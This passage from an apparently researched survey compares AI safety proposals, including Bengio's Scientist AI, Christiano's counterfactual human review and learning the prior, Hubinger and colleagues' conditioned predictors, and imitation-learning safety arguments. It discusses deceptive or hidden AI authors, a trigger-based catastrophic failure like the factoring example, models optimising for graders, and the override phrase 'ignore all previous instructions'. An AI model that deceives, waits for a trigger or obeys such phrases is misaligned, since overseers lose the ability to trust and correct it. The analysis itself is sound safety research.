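| The predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
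| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |

The requirement about mechanisms is that whatever produces a future event also produced some past event. This is plausible for physics and for the dosing function, which will run the same code on the next patient as on the last. For a new kind of institution, or a technology nobody has used, the shared mechanism may exist only at the level of atoms or individual human decisions, and predicting from there could be hopeless in practice. Even when past and future events share a mechanism, the past events may not be enough to identify it. For example, the curve y = x² follows one rule everywhere, but many other rules fit its points between 0 and 1 almost as well.

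The argument from compression is that one fact can explain many claims. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that fact explains why doctors, patients and journal articles in several languages report that it does. A model without the fact would need a separate explanation for each report. The argument works best where many sources had independent access to the fact. When people share a mistake, a short account of why they believe it may explain their statements better than the truth does. Christiano's worry about reused machinery also applies, since most of the records are communication acts and the predictor has to model what people say.

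That makes the assumption about meaning especially important. The words "this function is correct" could come to mean "a competent engineer would call this function correct." The researchers reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with translations, paraphrases, logical consequences and measurements. Each record of a test that contradicts an engineer does distinguish this meaning from the intended one. But "an engineer who had seen all the tests would call it correct" also fits those records, and it differs from the intended meaning only for bugs that no test has exposed.

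When asked after his talk which part of the program was most likely to prove hard, Bengio named this kind of drift. He has arguments that it won't happen but can't rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings of the predictor's latent variables match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. That should catch large changes of meaning, but it seems less likely to catch a shift from "correct" to "what experts would call correct", because ordinary models learned the word from the same experts.

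The convergence assumption covers the questions people ask after release, which means assuming that distribution shift does no harm. Bengio's rephrasing of uncertain questions doesn't avoid this problem. "The posterior probability that the guest enjoyed dinner is below 0.7" has a definite answer, given the prior and the data, but nobody can compute it, so the predictor's answer can't be checked either.

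Even if the predictor converged perfectly to the posterior, some of its answers would still depend on the prior. Suppose the records contain only the 1,000 snippets on which the engineer's verdicts were all correct. One hypothesis is that the engineer is equally reliable on a new kind of code, and another is that the engineer will pass all the new code although half of it is faulty. Both fit the records perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the first hypothesis started with a weight of 0.8, the posterior probability that a new snippet the engineer passes is correct is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it started with 0.2, the probability is 0.6. Either answer is faithful to its posterior, and the records can't show which prior was better.

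Friedl and colleagues state that their results cover the Scientist AI. Their definitions do, but their theorems have further conditions. One theorem assumes training that rewards agreement with a fallible evaluator, whereas the Scientist AI would treat the evaluator's verdicts as evidence. If records of program runs reveal the engineer's leap-year mistakes, the predictor can get full marks both for predicting that the engineer will pass a leap-year function and for reporting that the function is probably faulty. This is an advantage over training on the verdicts as if they were true.

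The other theorem assumes that training does not favor any one predictor among those that do equally well in training. An objective minimized only by the posterior would make training favor the posterior, even on unchecked questions, so both sets of results can be correct. The remaining dispute is whether developers can construct such an objective from records and a prior, and whether its factual wording will have the meaning they intend. If a predictor that shifts this meaning can reach the same loss, training would no longer favor the posterior and could again produce the evaluation simulator.

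### Objections and replies

The researchers concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They can query anything the predictor can express in words, but its internal computations might contain beliefs that never appear in an explanation. They argue that the safety bound doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden goal would either show up in the explanations or cause many coordinated errors about harm, which are unlikely under the bound. This argument depends on the case for C_bad and R_shell being small.

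Another worry is that the best explanation of the data might involve a hidden malicious agent. The researchers reply that a posterior can describe such an agent without acting like one. If the posterior gave substantial weight to this explanation, it would assign a high probability to the agent's harmful plans, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. The researchers exclude the case in which someone chooses the prior or the records so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

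They also expect some resistance to manipulation by users. An instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" enters the system as a record that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor isn't trained to obey instructions. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a stated moral principle, but they don't guarantee that it would converge on moral truth.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that the method falls short in both practice and theory, and that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as systems built to act. Other outside critics have objected that selecting for accuracy might itself produce a system with goals, and that a predictor cut off from feedback will grow less accurate as the world changes. Later training runs on new records would help with the second problem, but only after a delay.

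A more practical objection is that there is pressure to build agents. Bengio told Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that he wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents and then as the basis of his own agent. That agent would use the predictor to find actions that are likely to achieve a user's goal safely. He says that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent, but the published bound covers only the predictor. The mathematics also doesn't stop people from using an accurate predictor to do harm. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

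### What LawZero has tested

In the same interview, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that his approach needs only changes to the training objective and to the way developers process the data, so companies could keep most of their existing techniques. The formal design, however, requires a predictor that starts from random parameters. The researchers say that experiments could instead continue training an existing language model on contextualized data. These experiments would provide evidence about accuracy and honesty, but a model that had already learned to imitate people would not meet the conditions of the safety argument.

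Wiblin suggested that if the approach made models more capable, the leading companies would be investing more in it. Bengio answered that they are absorbed in short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Wiblin also reported critics' concern that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while training a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions.

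Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on the system was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

LawZero has published little evidence from such tests. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experimental paper, which found that existing language models can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. This finding is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but the paper doesn't test a Scientist AI predictor. The list is incomplete, so other results may exist. An informative first experiment would be fairly small. It would train one model on contextualized code reviews and another on the same reviews as plain labels, then give both the honesty test Christiano proposed.

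## Proposals for predicting what people would write or conclude

Bengio worries that a predictor's "this function is correct" could come to mean "experts would call this function correct". Other researchers have proposed asking for the experts' opinion on purpose. An evaluation simulator fails only if its developers wanted the truth and got the evaluator's verdict instead. If they ask for a person's judgment, a predictor that reports that judgment is faithful. They can then get better answers by asking what the person would conclude with more time, better background reading or better colleagues. A judgment is also easier to check than most hidden facts, because developers can ask someone to make it.

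### Acting on a predicted objection

People often talk about three ways of supervising a machine: it acts alone, it does what a person tells it, or it acts while a person watches and can step in. *Human in counterfactual loop* adds a fourth, in which the system acts on what it predicts a person would say and asks the person only when Christiano's biased coin comes up heads.

Suppose an automated trader follows the rule "buy anything that will probably be worth more tomorrow". A court may have frozen the asset, or the purchase may be unethical or cause a political scandal. Nobody can list every such problem in advance, but a person who looked at the purchase would probably notice. The trader therefore estimates

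P(the person objects | this purchase, and the coin comes up heads)

and holds back if the probability is high. The condition "heads" is there because only then will there be a reply to compare with the prediction. At Christiano's rate of one check in 100,000, a trader that considers a million purchases a day would send about ten for review, which gives one reviewer around 48 minutes for each. The reviewer can afford to be slow because the trader has already acted on the prediction. Christiano suggests that a group could do the reviewing, and even, as an extreme case, a whole democracy.

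If the predictor is very good, any failure is either a rare prediction error or a mistake that the reviewer would have made too. A weak predictor will miss some objections, but Christiano argues that its failures won't come from having different preferences from the reviewer, since its only task is to predict what the reviewer would say. This isn't obvious, because a poor prediction of one person may be a good prediction of someone with different preferences.

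Christiano also proposes a test for deciding when to trust such a system. People record the circumstances of some past decisions, and a panel then studies each one at length. Suppose the operator who decided on the spot agreed with the panel in 150 of 200 cases, and an AI correctly predicts the panel's conclusion in 170. The AI is then the better guide to what people would think after careful study. Christiano believes that such a result would greatly weaken the usual objection to automated decisions, including human rights concerns about autonomous weapons. He worries more that these weapons will make killing cheap and nearly free of risk for the attacker.

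The coin flips let developers score how well the system predicts the reviewer, but not whether the reviewer was right. They also don't make a system cooperate. A capable system trying to exclude people from the process would still have many ways to do it, and the predictor is one more part that could fail.

### From quick judgments to slow ones

The same method could in principle predict what someone would conclude after a month of work, but each check would take a month. A hundred checks would take one person about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. For a judgment that takes decades to form, there would be no checks.

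An approach that takes less work is to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict how a judgment changes as people think longer. People might tend to believe a political claim at first because it contains a precise number, then change their minds once they look the number up. The nonprofit Ought tried this with researchers at Oxford in 2018. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments, some quick and some slower, about rough numerical estimates and the truth of political statements. The researchers reported that their data had serious limitations and that a good test would need more work, so the attempt provides little evidence about whether the idea works.

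A success would have applied only to the amounts of time that people actually spent. If a predictor has learned from judgments made after a minute, an hour and a day, its answer for a year is an extrapolation. The entrants who wanted to train a reporter on a series of ever more careful evaluators faced the same problem. There may also be no single answer to what a person would conclude after a year, since that depends on what the person reads and whom they talk to.

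### Learning the prior

Answering some questions requires learning from more data than anyone could read. In 2020 Christiano proposed a method for such questions, called "learning the prior". Suppose developers have forecasts and outcomes from the last few years and want predictions about the coming decade. Ordinarily they would train a network on the past questions and apply it to the new ones. But many rules fit the past data equally well, and the network's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Christiano wants people's judgment to determine how what was learned from the past applies to new cases.

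If the past data were small, a person could read all of it and then forecast every new question. If there were too many new questions, people could forecast a random sample of them, and a model could learn to predict those forecasts and handle the rest. When the past data are also too large to read, the method adds Z, a few pages of background assumptions that summarize what the data teach:

1. A search procedure proposes a version of Z. It might include the assumption that each person with a new disease infects between two and three others.
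2. People judge how plausible Z is on its face. This gives Prior(Z).
3. People take Z as given and say how likely each possible answer y is for a question x. They do this for a sample of past and new questions, and a model, f, learns to predict their probabilities.
4. The search looks for the Z that maximizes log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over past questions with known answers.
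5. Using the best Z, f predicts what people would say about the new questions.

In practice, the search and the training of f run in parallel, and nobody has to think about more than one question at a time.

The formula in step 4 balances plausibility against fit, so enough data can overcome people's doubts about a version of Z. Suppose people give one version a prior probability of 0.2, and someone who accepts it typically gives a probability of 0.7 to what actually happened. They give a stranger version a prior of only 0.0001, but it raises the typical probability to 0.8. After 20 past questions, the plausible version scores −8.7 and the strange one −13.7. After 100 questions, the scores are −37.3 and −31.5, so the strange version scores higher.

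If two versions fit the past equally well, the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. The engineer's 1,000 correct verdicts couldn't determine which prior a Scientist AI should have. Under Christiano's method, people supply the prior, and most of them would presumably expect an engineer to miss some subtle bugs.

Z is therefore scored against past outcomes, and f against people's fresh judgments. Nobody checks the forecasts about the coming decade against actual outcomes early enough to help, so users have to trust that people who accept Z reason well from it.

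### Spot checks and objections

Evan Hubinger argued that the main benefit of this method is "verifiability", meaning that developers can still check its answers. They can pick a new question at random, give Z to a person, and compare that person's forecast with the model's, even though they can't look up what will happen in 2036. As with Christiano's coin flips, the sample is representative, but the comparison measures only the model's agreement with the person.

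Hubinger would also allow an easier check, in which the person reads the model's justification and decides whether it is convincing, without working out a forecast themselves. A commenter asked whether being convinced of something is good enough evidence that it is true. Hubinger shared some of this concern but pointed out that other oversight methods rely on similar assumptions. The commenter's doubt seems justified, because a model checked only this way can do well by being persuasive.

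Several readers pointed out that people's forecasts don't completely replace the network's own tendencies, since f is also a neural network. Christiano replied that networks do well on random samples from the same pool of questions, and f only has to answer the questions left out of such a sample. One reader then imagined a model that trains on N of people's answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a random 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. This model has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that very rare failures need a separate solution.

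A specific event can also trigger a failure. A model might forecast sensibly from Z until someone publishes the factors of a certain enormous number, and from then on predict a billion cases of the disease. Testers can't fake that event, because they can't factor the number. Random checks would find nothing wrong before the event and would catch the problem only after it had begun.

The limit on Z is more fundamental. A person with a few pages of notes will usually forecast worse than a network trained on a billion records, so developers who want to compete with ordinary training need a much larger Z. Christiano suggested something like a library, which a model would store and write out on request. People could use it without reading it all if two models debated each question in front of them and quoted the relevant passages, but the quality of the forecasts would then depend on whether debate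 works.

Christiano was excited about the idea when he published it, but later wrote in the comments that he had become less optimistic about this kind of compression. He had come to think that Z would have to be roughly as large as the network's parameters and reflect their structure. Reading Z would then be much like reading the network, which is the problem that developers of a reporter for the vault already face. The later analysis *notes on learning the prior* also treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a finished plan, and identifies how to represent these background assumptions as the central issue.

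### Asking for text from a stated situation

Hubinger and colleagues start from existing language models. Developers train these models to predict text that people have written, websites have published, and the developers have collected and filtered. The researchers compare the process that produces this text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt gives the model what the camera has already shown, and the model predicts what it will show next. To get good research, they would describe a situation in which people have done good research and have the model predict the text.

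They tried a simple version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to present the text as an Alignment Research Center technical report, it wrote an introduction to a report offering a full solution. The new heading clearly changed how the model described the text's contents, but it may not have changed the quality of the research.

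A prompt can specify only what would be observed. Developers can ask what text would follow if a respected journal had published a proof, but they can't directly ask what text would follow if the proof were correct. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the diamond in the vault. Hubinger and colleagues leave it unsolved and ask what people could safely do with a predictor in the meantime.

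Developers can score such a model on held-back text and on text that people write later, but not on what it writes for a situation that never arose. They also have to trust that the model interprets the situation as they intended. It may treat a remarkable textbook as an April Fools' joke, or a description of the year 2050 as present-day fiction. An earlier GPT-3.5 model often labeled newspaper articles fake when they were dated after 2022, though it had labeled the same articles real with earlier dates. It sometimes labeled an article fake when it was dated 2050 and real again when it was dated 2100. Yet it did not flag a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling all training text with its real date and web address, so that developers can prompt the model for a page from a reliable site on a given day.

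### The likeliest author

The main danger they identify is that the likeliest author of excellent text may be an AI. Suppose that, in the situation the prompt describes, people write 30% of research papers and AI systems write 70%. Suppose also that 1% of the people's papers and 50% of the AI systems' papers are good enough to meet the condition in the prompt. The chance that a person wrote a paper that meets it is

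(0.3 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.003 / 0.353

or about 0.85%. The developers asked for good research and hoped for human researchers, but more than 99% of the time the model will predict what an AI would write.

Chess has already gone through this change. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, while by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. GPT-3.5 also seemed somewhat able to identify who was writing. When Hubinger and colleagues had it write an article about the future of AI and then complete the sentence "This article was written by", it answered "an AI writer". When they put the same sentence at the beginning of the article, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's later training could have taught the model to describe itself as an AI.

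An AI author may have aims of its own. If the model expects that by next year a deceptive AI will be publishing research to manipulate its readers, its best prediction of next year's research may be manipulative. This can happen even if the model is less capable than that AI and has read nothing by it. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a person who tries as hard as possible to do what a malicious superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to take that person's advice, even though they have only human abilities. If dangerous AI systems are unlikely in the future, the predictions will mostly be safe, but people will also need them less. The method therefore needs some way to make the model more likely to predict what a human author would write.

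### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to describe a world with fewer AI systems. The prompt could say that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that a nuclear war has set civilization back but left enough safety researchers alive to keep working. In the example above, if this cut the AI systems' share of papers from 70% to 1%, people would have written about 66% of the good ones. For people to have written 99% of the good ones, the AI share would have to fall to about one paper in 5,000.

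Such events are improbable, and improbable text has another possible explanation, which is that a powerful AI already exists and is faking what the camera sees. Let h be the probability that the model gives to such a hidden AI, and c the chance that the text would appear without one. If the hidden AI would be sure to produce the text, the probability that it did is

h / (h + (1 − h)c)

With h at one in 10,000:

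| Chance of the text without a hidden AI | Probability that a hidden AI produced it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Developers therefore can't rule out every AI by adding more conditions. Once the whole description is less likely than a hidden AI, each further condition makes the problem worse. Any such limit depends on the model's beliefs, which may differ from the developers'.

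Training only on text from before AI writing became common would lower both h and the AI systems' share. But the training data would be smaller and would contain nothing more recent. If it included recent text and the prompt described a different past, the data would contradict the prompt, and the model might treat the prompt as fiction.

Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns that the data it predicts never includes any. If the filter missed some, the training data would contradict this. A manipulative AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, and the filter wouldn't remove their text.

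Another option is to divide a project among many short, separate predictions, each requiring only modest progress. The results can't go back into the next prompt, because a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The risk also accumulates across predictions. If each has an independent 1% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of including at least one. The risk would grow less if only the developers are unsure whether such AI systems exist and the model already assigns their existence a probability near 0 or 1, since the predictions would then be all safe or all unsafe.

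Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting only outputs that a computer can verify, such as formal proofs. They objected in 2023 that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in that form, though this is less true of mathematics now. Finally, developers can ask for less, because a condition that people and AI systems meet equally often doesn't favor the AI, although in the example 70% of the papers would still have AI authors. The researchers estimate that the most developers could ask for is about what a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. They hope this would be enough to help make the next generation of models safe, and accept that the method fails beyond that limit.

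Predicting only people also creates a problem for chatbot developers. If a user asks whether the chatbot is human, a model that accurately predicts a helpful human's reply will answer "yes", which is false.

### Post-training and AI-written research

All of this assumes that the model is still a predictor when people use it. After training a model to predict text, companies adjust it with examples and rewards before releasing it. This stage, called post-training, often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward. Hubinger and colleagues wrote when most of the computing went into training models to predict text, and they hoped that post-training mainly selects a situation for the model to predict.

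There is a mathematical argument for that hope. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best possible result of such training is

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

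This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose 1% of the original model's answers are good, and good answers get a reward of 1 while others get 0. With β = 1/4, the share of good answers rises to about 36%, and with β = 1/8, to about 97%. The trained model would still be a predictor, but one conditioned on strong evidence that the answer is good.

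Even if real training behaved this way, the most likely author of a good paper would still be an AI system. The reward raises the probability of good papers by people and by AI systems in the same proportion, so people would still have written only 0.85% of the good ones. Developers also don't know exactly which situation they have selected. For example, rewards for helpfulness are consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Real training also departs from the formula in at least one known way, since models often settle on one kind of well-rewarded answer and stop producing others that are just as good.

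The penalty may not restrain a capable model either. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that it becomes unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. A predictor that is uncertain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the person would take a harmful action once in a trillion times, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for taking that action every time is then ln(1,000), or about 7, instead of the roughly 28 it would be with an exact model of the person. If the action earns enough reward to outweigh the smaller penalty, the model will take it.

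Hubinger and colleagues' hope is also hard to reconcile with Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 increasingly followed its estimate of what its grader rewarded. One could still call this prediction, but the model would be predicting whatever text the grader will score highly, which makes it an evaluation simulator again.

The way research is written has changed too. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the share of astronomy papers written with such help reached 87% in the first half of 2026, with a likely range of 77% to 95%. The estimate counts any paper in which a model played some part in the writing, and almost all authors who declare such help say they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing.

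This makes "written by a person" hard to define for Hubinger and colleagues' proposal. Developers who removed every astronomy paper with traces of a language model would lose most of the recent literature, but to keep the papers that a model had only edited, they would need to know how much it had edited. Excluding one suspicious type of paper, such as reviews of earlier work, wouldn't help much. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that language models generate a larger percentage of reviews than of other papers, but that in computer science they generate almost six times as many other papers as reviews. Recent research will therefore give a model trained on it good grounds for predicting AI authors, and asking the model for better papers will probably strengthen that prediction.

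### Whether an imperfect copy keeps a person's values

Even a model that does try to predict people won't do it perfectly. Dai asks whether an approximate prediction of a person could be "a human-like agent with non-human values". A predicted doctor might match the real doctor's advice on every common illness but lack the doctor's reluctance to deceive a dying patient, because few records show that reluctance. The proposals that use Christiano's predicted reviewer, the people who reason from Z, and the imagined researchers of Hubinger and colleagues all depend on the predicted people having human values.

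Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that AI trained to imitate people probably won't cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation, and training pushes it toward being a good one. They also answer six arguments to the contrary.

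One objection comes from the researcher David Krueger. "Achieve this goal" is often a simpler description than "achieve this goal as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler version and pursue the goal more thoroughly than a person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful people, such as engineers making ever smaller chips, don't first take over the world to be sure of succeeding, so the data contradict the simpler description. An imitator could explain most of its data as human behavior and a few special cases as perfect planning, but that would be more complicated than explaining all of it as human behavior.

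Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and that whatever part of the system makes those decisions might seek power in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part needs to model only how its choices affect the computation it belongs to. They argue that also modeling how those choices could affect the outside world would make it more complex and would never have improved a prediction.

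They also consider an imitator containing a hidden agent that behaves well in training while waiting for a chance to act. During training, the agent's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They argue that this job takes no ability, so training should tend to replace the agent with something more useful, but they admit that the argument isn't conclusive.

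These replies work best against sudden, extreme failures. They do less to answer Dai's concern that an imperfect copy could have slightly wrong values without a secret plan. A critic also objected that nobody knows what people would do with total power, because nobody has ever had it, so even a perfect copy of an ordinary person might be dangerous if it were much more powerful than the original. The critic still thinks imitation is probably safe, but only because it seems unlikely to give an AI that much power.

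Imitating a person for safety also limits what a system can do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an imitator with a cautious agent that pursues rewards under a person's guidance. It argues informally that the agent should do modestly better than the person, since people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely, and an imitator would miss them too. Hubinger and colleagues similarly prefer prediction to plain imitation because a predictor can describe researchers more able than any it has read, as long as such people could exist. But nobody has examples of those researchers to compare with the predictor's version, so their values are even harder to verify.

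Small errors can also build up, because one mistake can lead an imitator into situations the person never faced. If the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the person would have reached, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 30, that is 0.9 mistakes, compared with 0.03 if it faced only situations the person would have reached.

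*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that asks the person it imitates for help when it is unsure. It keeps many models of the person and updates their probabilities as it observes the person's actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives that action, and asks the person with the remaining probability. For example, if one of two leading models gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5, the imitator approves with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3, and asks the person with probability 0.2.

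An experiment tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The clients leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever left.

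The paper also proves that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This covers both small and large departures from the person's values, provided they lead to events the person would almost never have caused. But the proven limit is very loose, and the simulation went far better than it guarantees. With the travel agency's settings, and with all the models equally likely at the start, the limit is uninformative unless the event's probability with the person in charge is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹).

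The theorem also assumes that one of the imitator's models is exactly right about the person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They think it plausible that if the best available model rarely causes a certain kind of harm, the imitator will rarely cause it either. They haven't proved this, and even a proof wouldn't show whether the best available model shares the person's values.

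## How well models of human behavior predict new situations

The simulated travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment kept doing the same job for the same three clients. But people often want to predict behavior because something is about to change, as when a city considers a rule that no city has tried. Researchers increasingly make these predictions with behavioral proxies, which are models, personas or profiles that stand in for real people. A persona describes a person, including details such as their age, job and politics, and researchers put it in a language model's prompt to have the model answer as that person.

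The claim that a proxy works "in new situations" can refer to four different tests. Suppose a city has surveyed some of its residents about the buses and fitted a model to their answers:

- New people: other residents take the same survey.
- New questions: the survey now asks about trams.
- New rules: the city plans to double the bus fare and wants to know how many people will still ride.
- A new kind of task: residents have to negotiate with one another over where to put a bus depot.

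### New people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They scored language models by the probability each one gave to the participants' responses. Adding personal details to the prompt, such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, made almost no difference, changing the score by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. The result was much the same in developmental experiments, where age does affect behavior.

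Personas can still give the right overall mix of answers, because errors about individuals can cancel out. If 60 of 100 residents support a plan and a model labels 60 residents at random as supporters, its total is right, but on average it classifies only 52 of the 100 residents correctly.

More detailed information about people seems to improve predictions more. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Joon Sung Park and others that gave a language model long interviews with 1,000 people and had it predict their answers to a national survey. The model was 85% as accurate at predicting people's answers as the people were at repeating them two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match 68%. This tested the model on new questions, but only for people it already had information about. Other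 comparisons have gone less well. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports five systematic distortions in models of this kind, and *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which such models did not reproduce the views of the people they represented.

Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with post-trained versions. The post-trained versions nearly always predicted people less well, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions and 0.14 after training to reason. These effects are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving. A likely reason is that post-training rewards correct answers, and people often give wrong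 ones. A company that improves its assistant may therefore be making it worse at predicting the people who use it.

### New questions

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on how Americans had answered about 1,050 survey questions, then tested it on other questions from the same collection. Jo compared the predicted and actual answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If a model predicts that everyone will choose 3 on a five-point scale, and people split evenly between 2 and 4, the two averages are equal but the distance is 1.

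Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions, nearly as low as the 0.12 on the training questions. More than half of this improvement was possible without teaching the model anything about particular opinions. A single adjustment to how widely the original model spread its probabilities, the same for every question, reduced the distance to 0.17.

Luke Hewitt and other researchers tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of whole experiments. They had it simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of 70 survey experiments, and compared the simulated effects with 469 real ones. Hullman and colleagues report that the correlation was roughly 0.85. It stayed high for studies that became public only after the model's training data ended. In a second collection, made up of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but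 comparable to that of expert forecasters.

However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation can't show. If three leaflets raise turnout by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect. A campaign could use the model to choose the best leaflet, but not to judge whether printing it was worth the cost.

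Simulations can also show effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result in simulation would be almost no evidence of whether the effect was real. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

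Training models on past experiments helps them predict later ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The strongest model's predictions were 36% more aligned with human responses in studies it had never seen.

### New rules

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested what happens when rules and incentives change. They used data from three families of games in which real people had played for money:

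- In public-goods games, each player repeatedly decides how much to put into a shared account that benefits the whole group. The designs differ in 14 ways, such as the group's size and whether players can talk, reward or punish.
- In bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody sees the others' values.
- In money-request games, two players each ask for an amount within a set range and receive it. They can also earn a bonus that depends on both requests, for instance by asking for exactly one less than the other player.

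Na and colleagues built profiles from earlier experiments in each family of games and tested them on later experiments with different people and designs. The public-goods profiles came from 366 games, and the test used 250 others under 40 new designs. In bargaining, the profiles came from games with two or three types of chip, and the test games had four. For money requests, they built profiles under 596 payoff designs and tested them under 884 others.

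The method has four steps:

1. The researchers list features of behavior that earlier literature suggests might matter. There were 30 for public goods, 20 for bargaining and 7 for money requests.
2. A language model reads the record of what someone did in an earlier experiment and rates each feature from 0 to 10, citing evidence. It leaves out any feature the record doesn't support. A player who contributes 20, 20 and 18, then drops to 4 after two others give nothing, might get an 8 for "withdrawal after adverse peer behavior".
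3. A second language model plays the games, with one of these profiles for each simulated player. The researchers first show it one feature at a time and keep the one that brings the simulations closest to the human results in the earlier experiments. They add further features only while each addition keeps helping.
4. They fix the choice of features and test it on the later experiments.

The profiles describe earlier players, not the people in the later experiments. The test is whether a simulated crowd of such players produces the same spread of outcomes as the new crowd. In public goods games, for example, the outcome is the group's efficiency, which measures its earnings on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything).

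To make the three families comparable, Na and colleagues turned the Wasserstein distance D between simulated and human outcomes into an alignment score:

score = 100 × (D_reference − D) / (D_reference − D_human)

D_reference is the distance for an uninformed guess. For public goods, that guess is an efficiency of 0.5 every time, and for the other two families it is random play within the rules. D_human is the expected distance between two samples of real people. A score of 0 therefore means no better than the uninformed guess, and 100 means as close as another human sample of the same size would typically be. In public goods, D_reference was 0.258 and D_human was 0.091. The best profile had a distance of 0.149, so it scored 100 × 0.110/0.168, or about 65.5.

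| Information given to the simulator | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |

The language model alone predicted public-goods games no better than guessing 0.5 every time. Adding information about how strongly each player pulls back when others behave badly closed about two thirds of the gap to a second human sample, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 37.6 to 68.1). In bargaining, the most useful feature was a tendency to propose large packages of chips, and in money requests it was sensitivity to payoffs.

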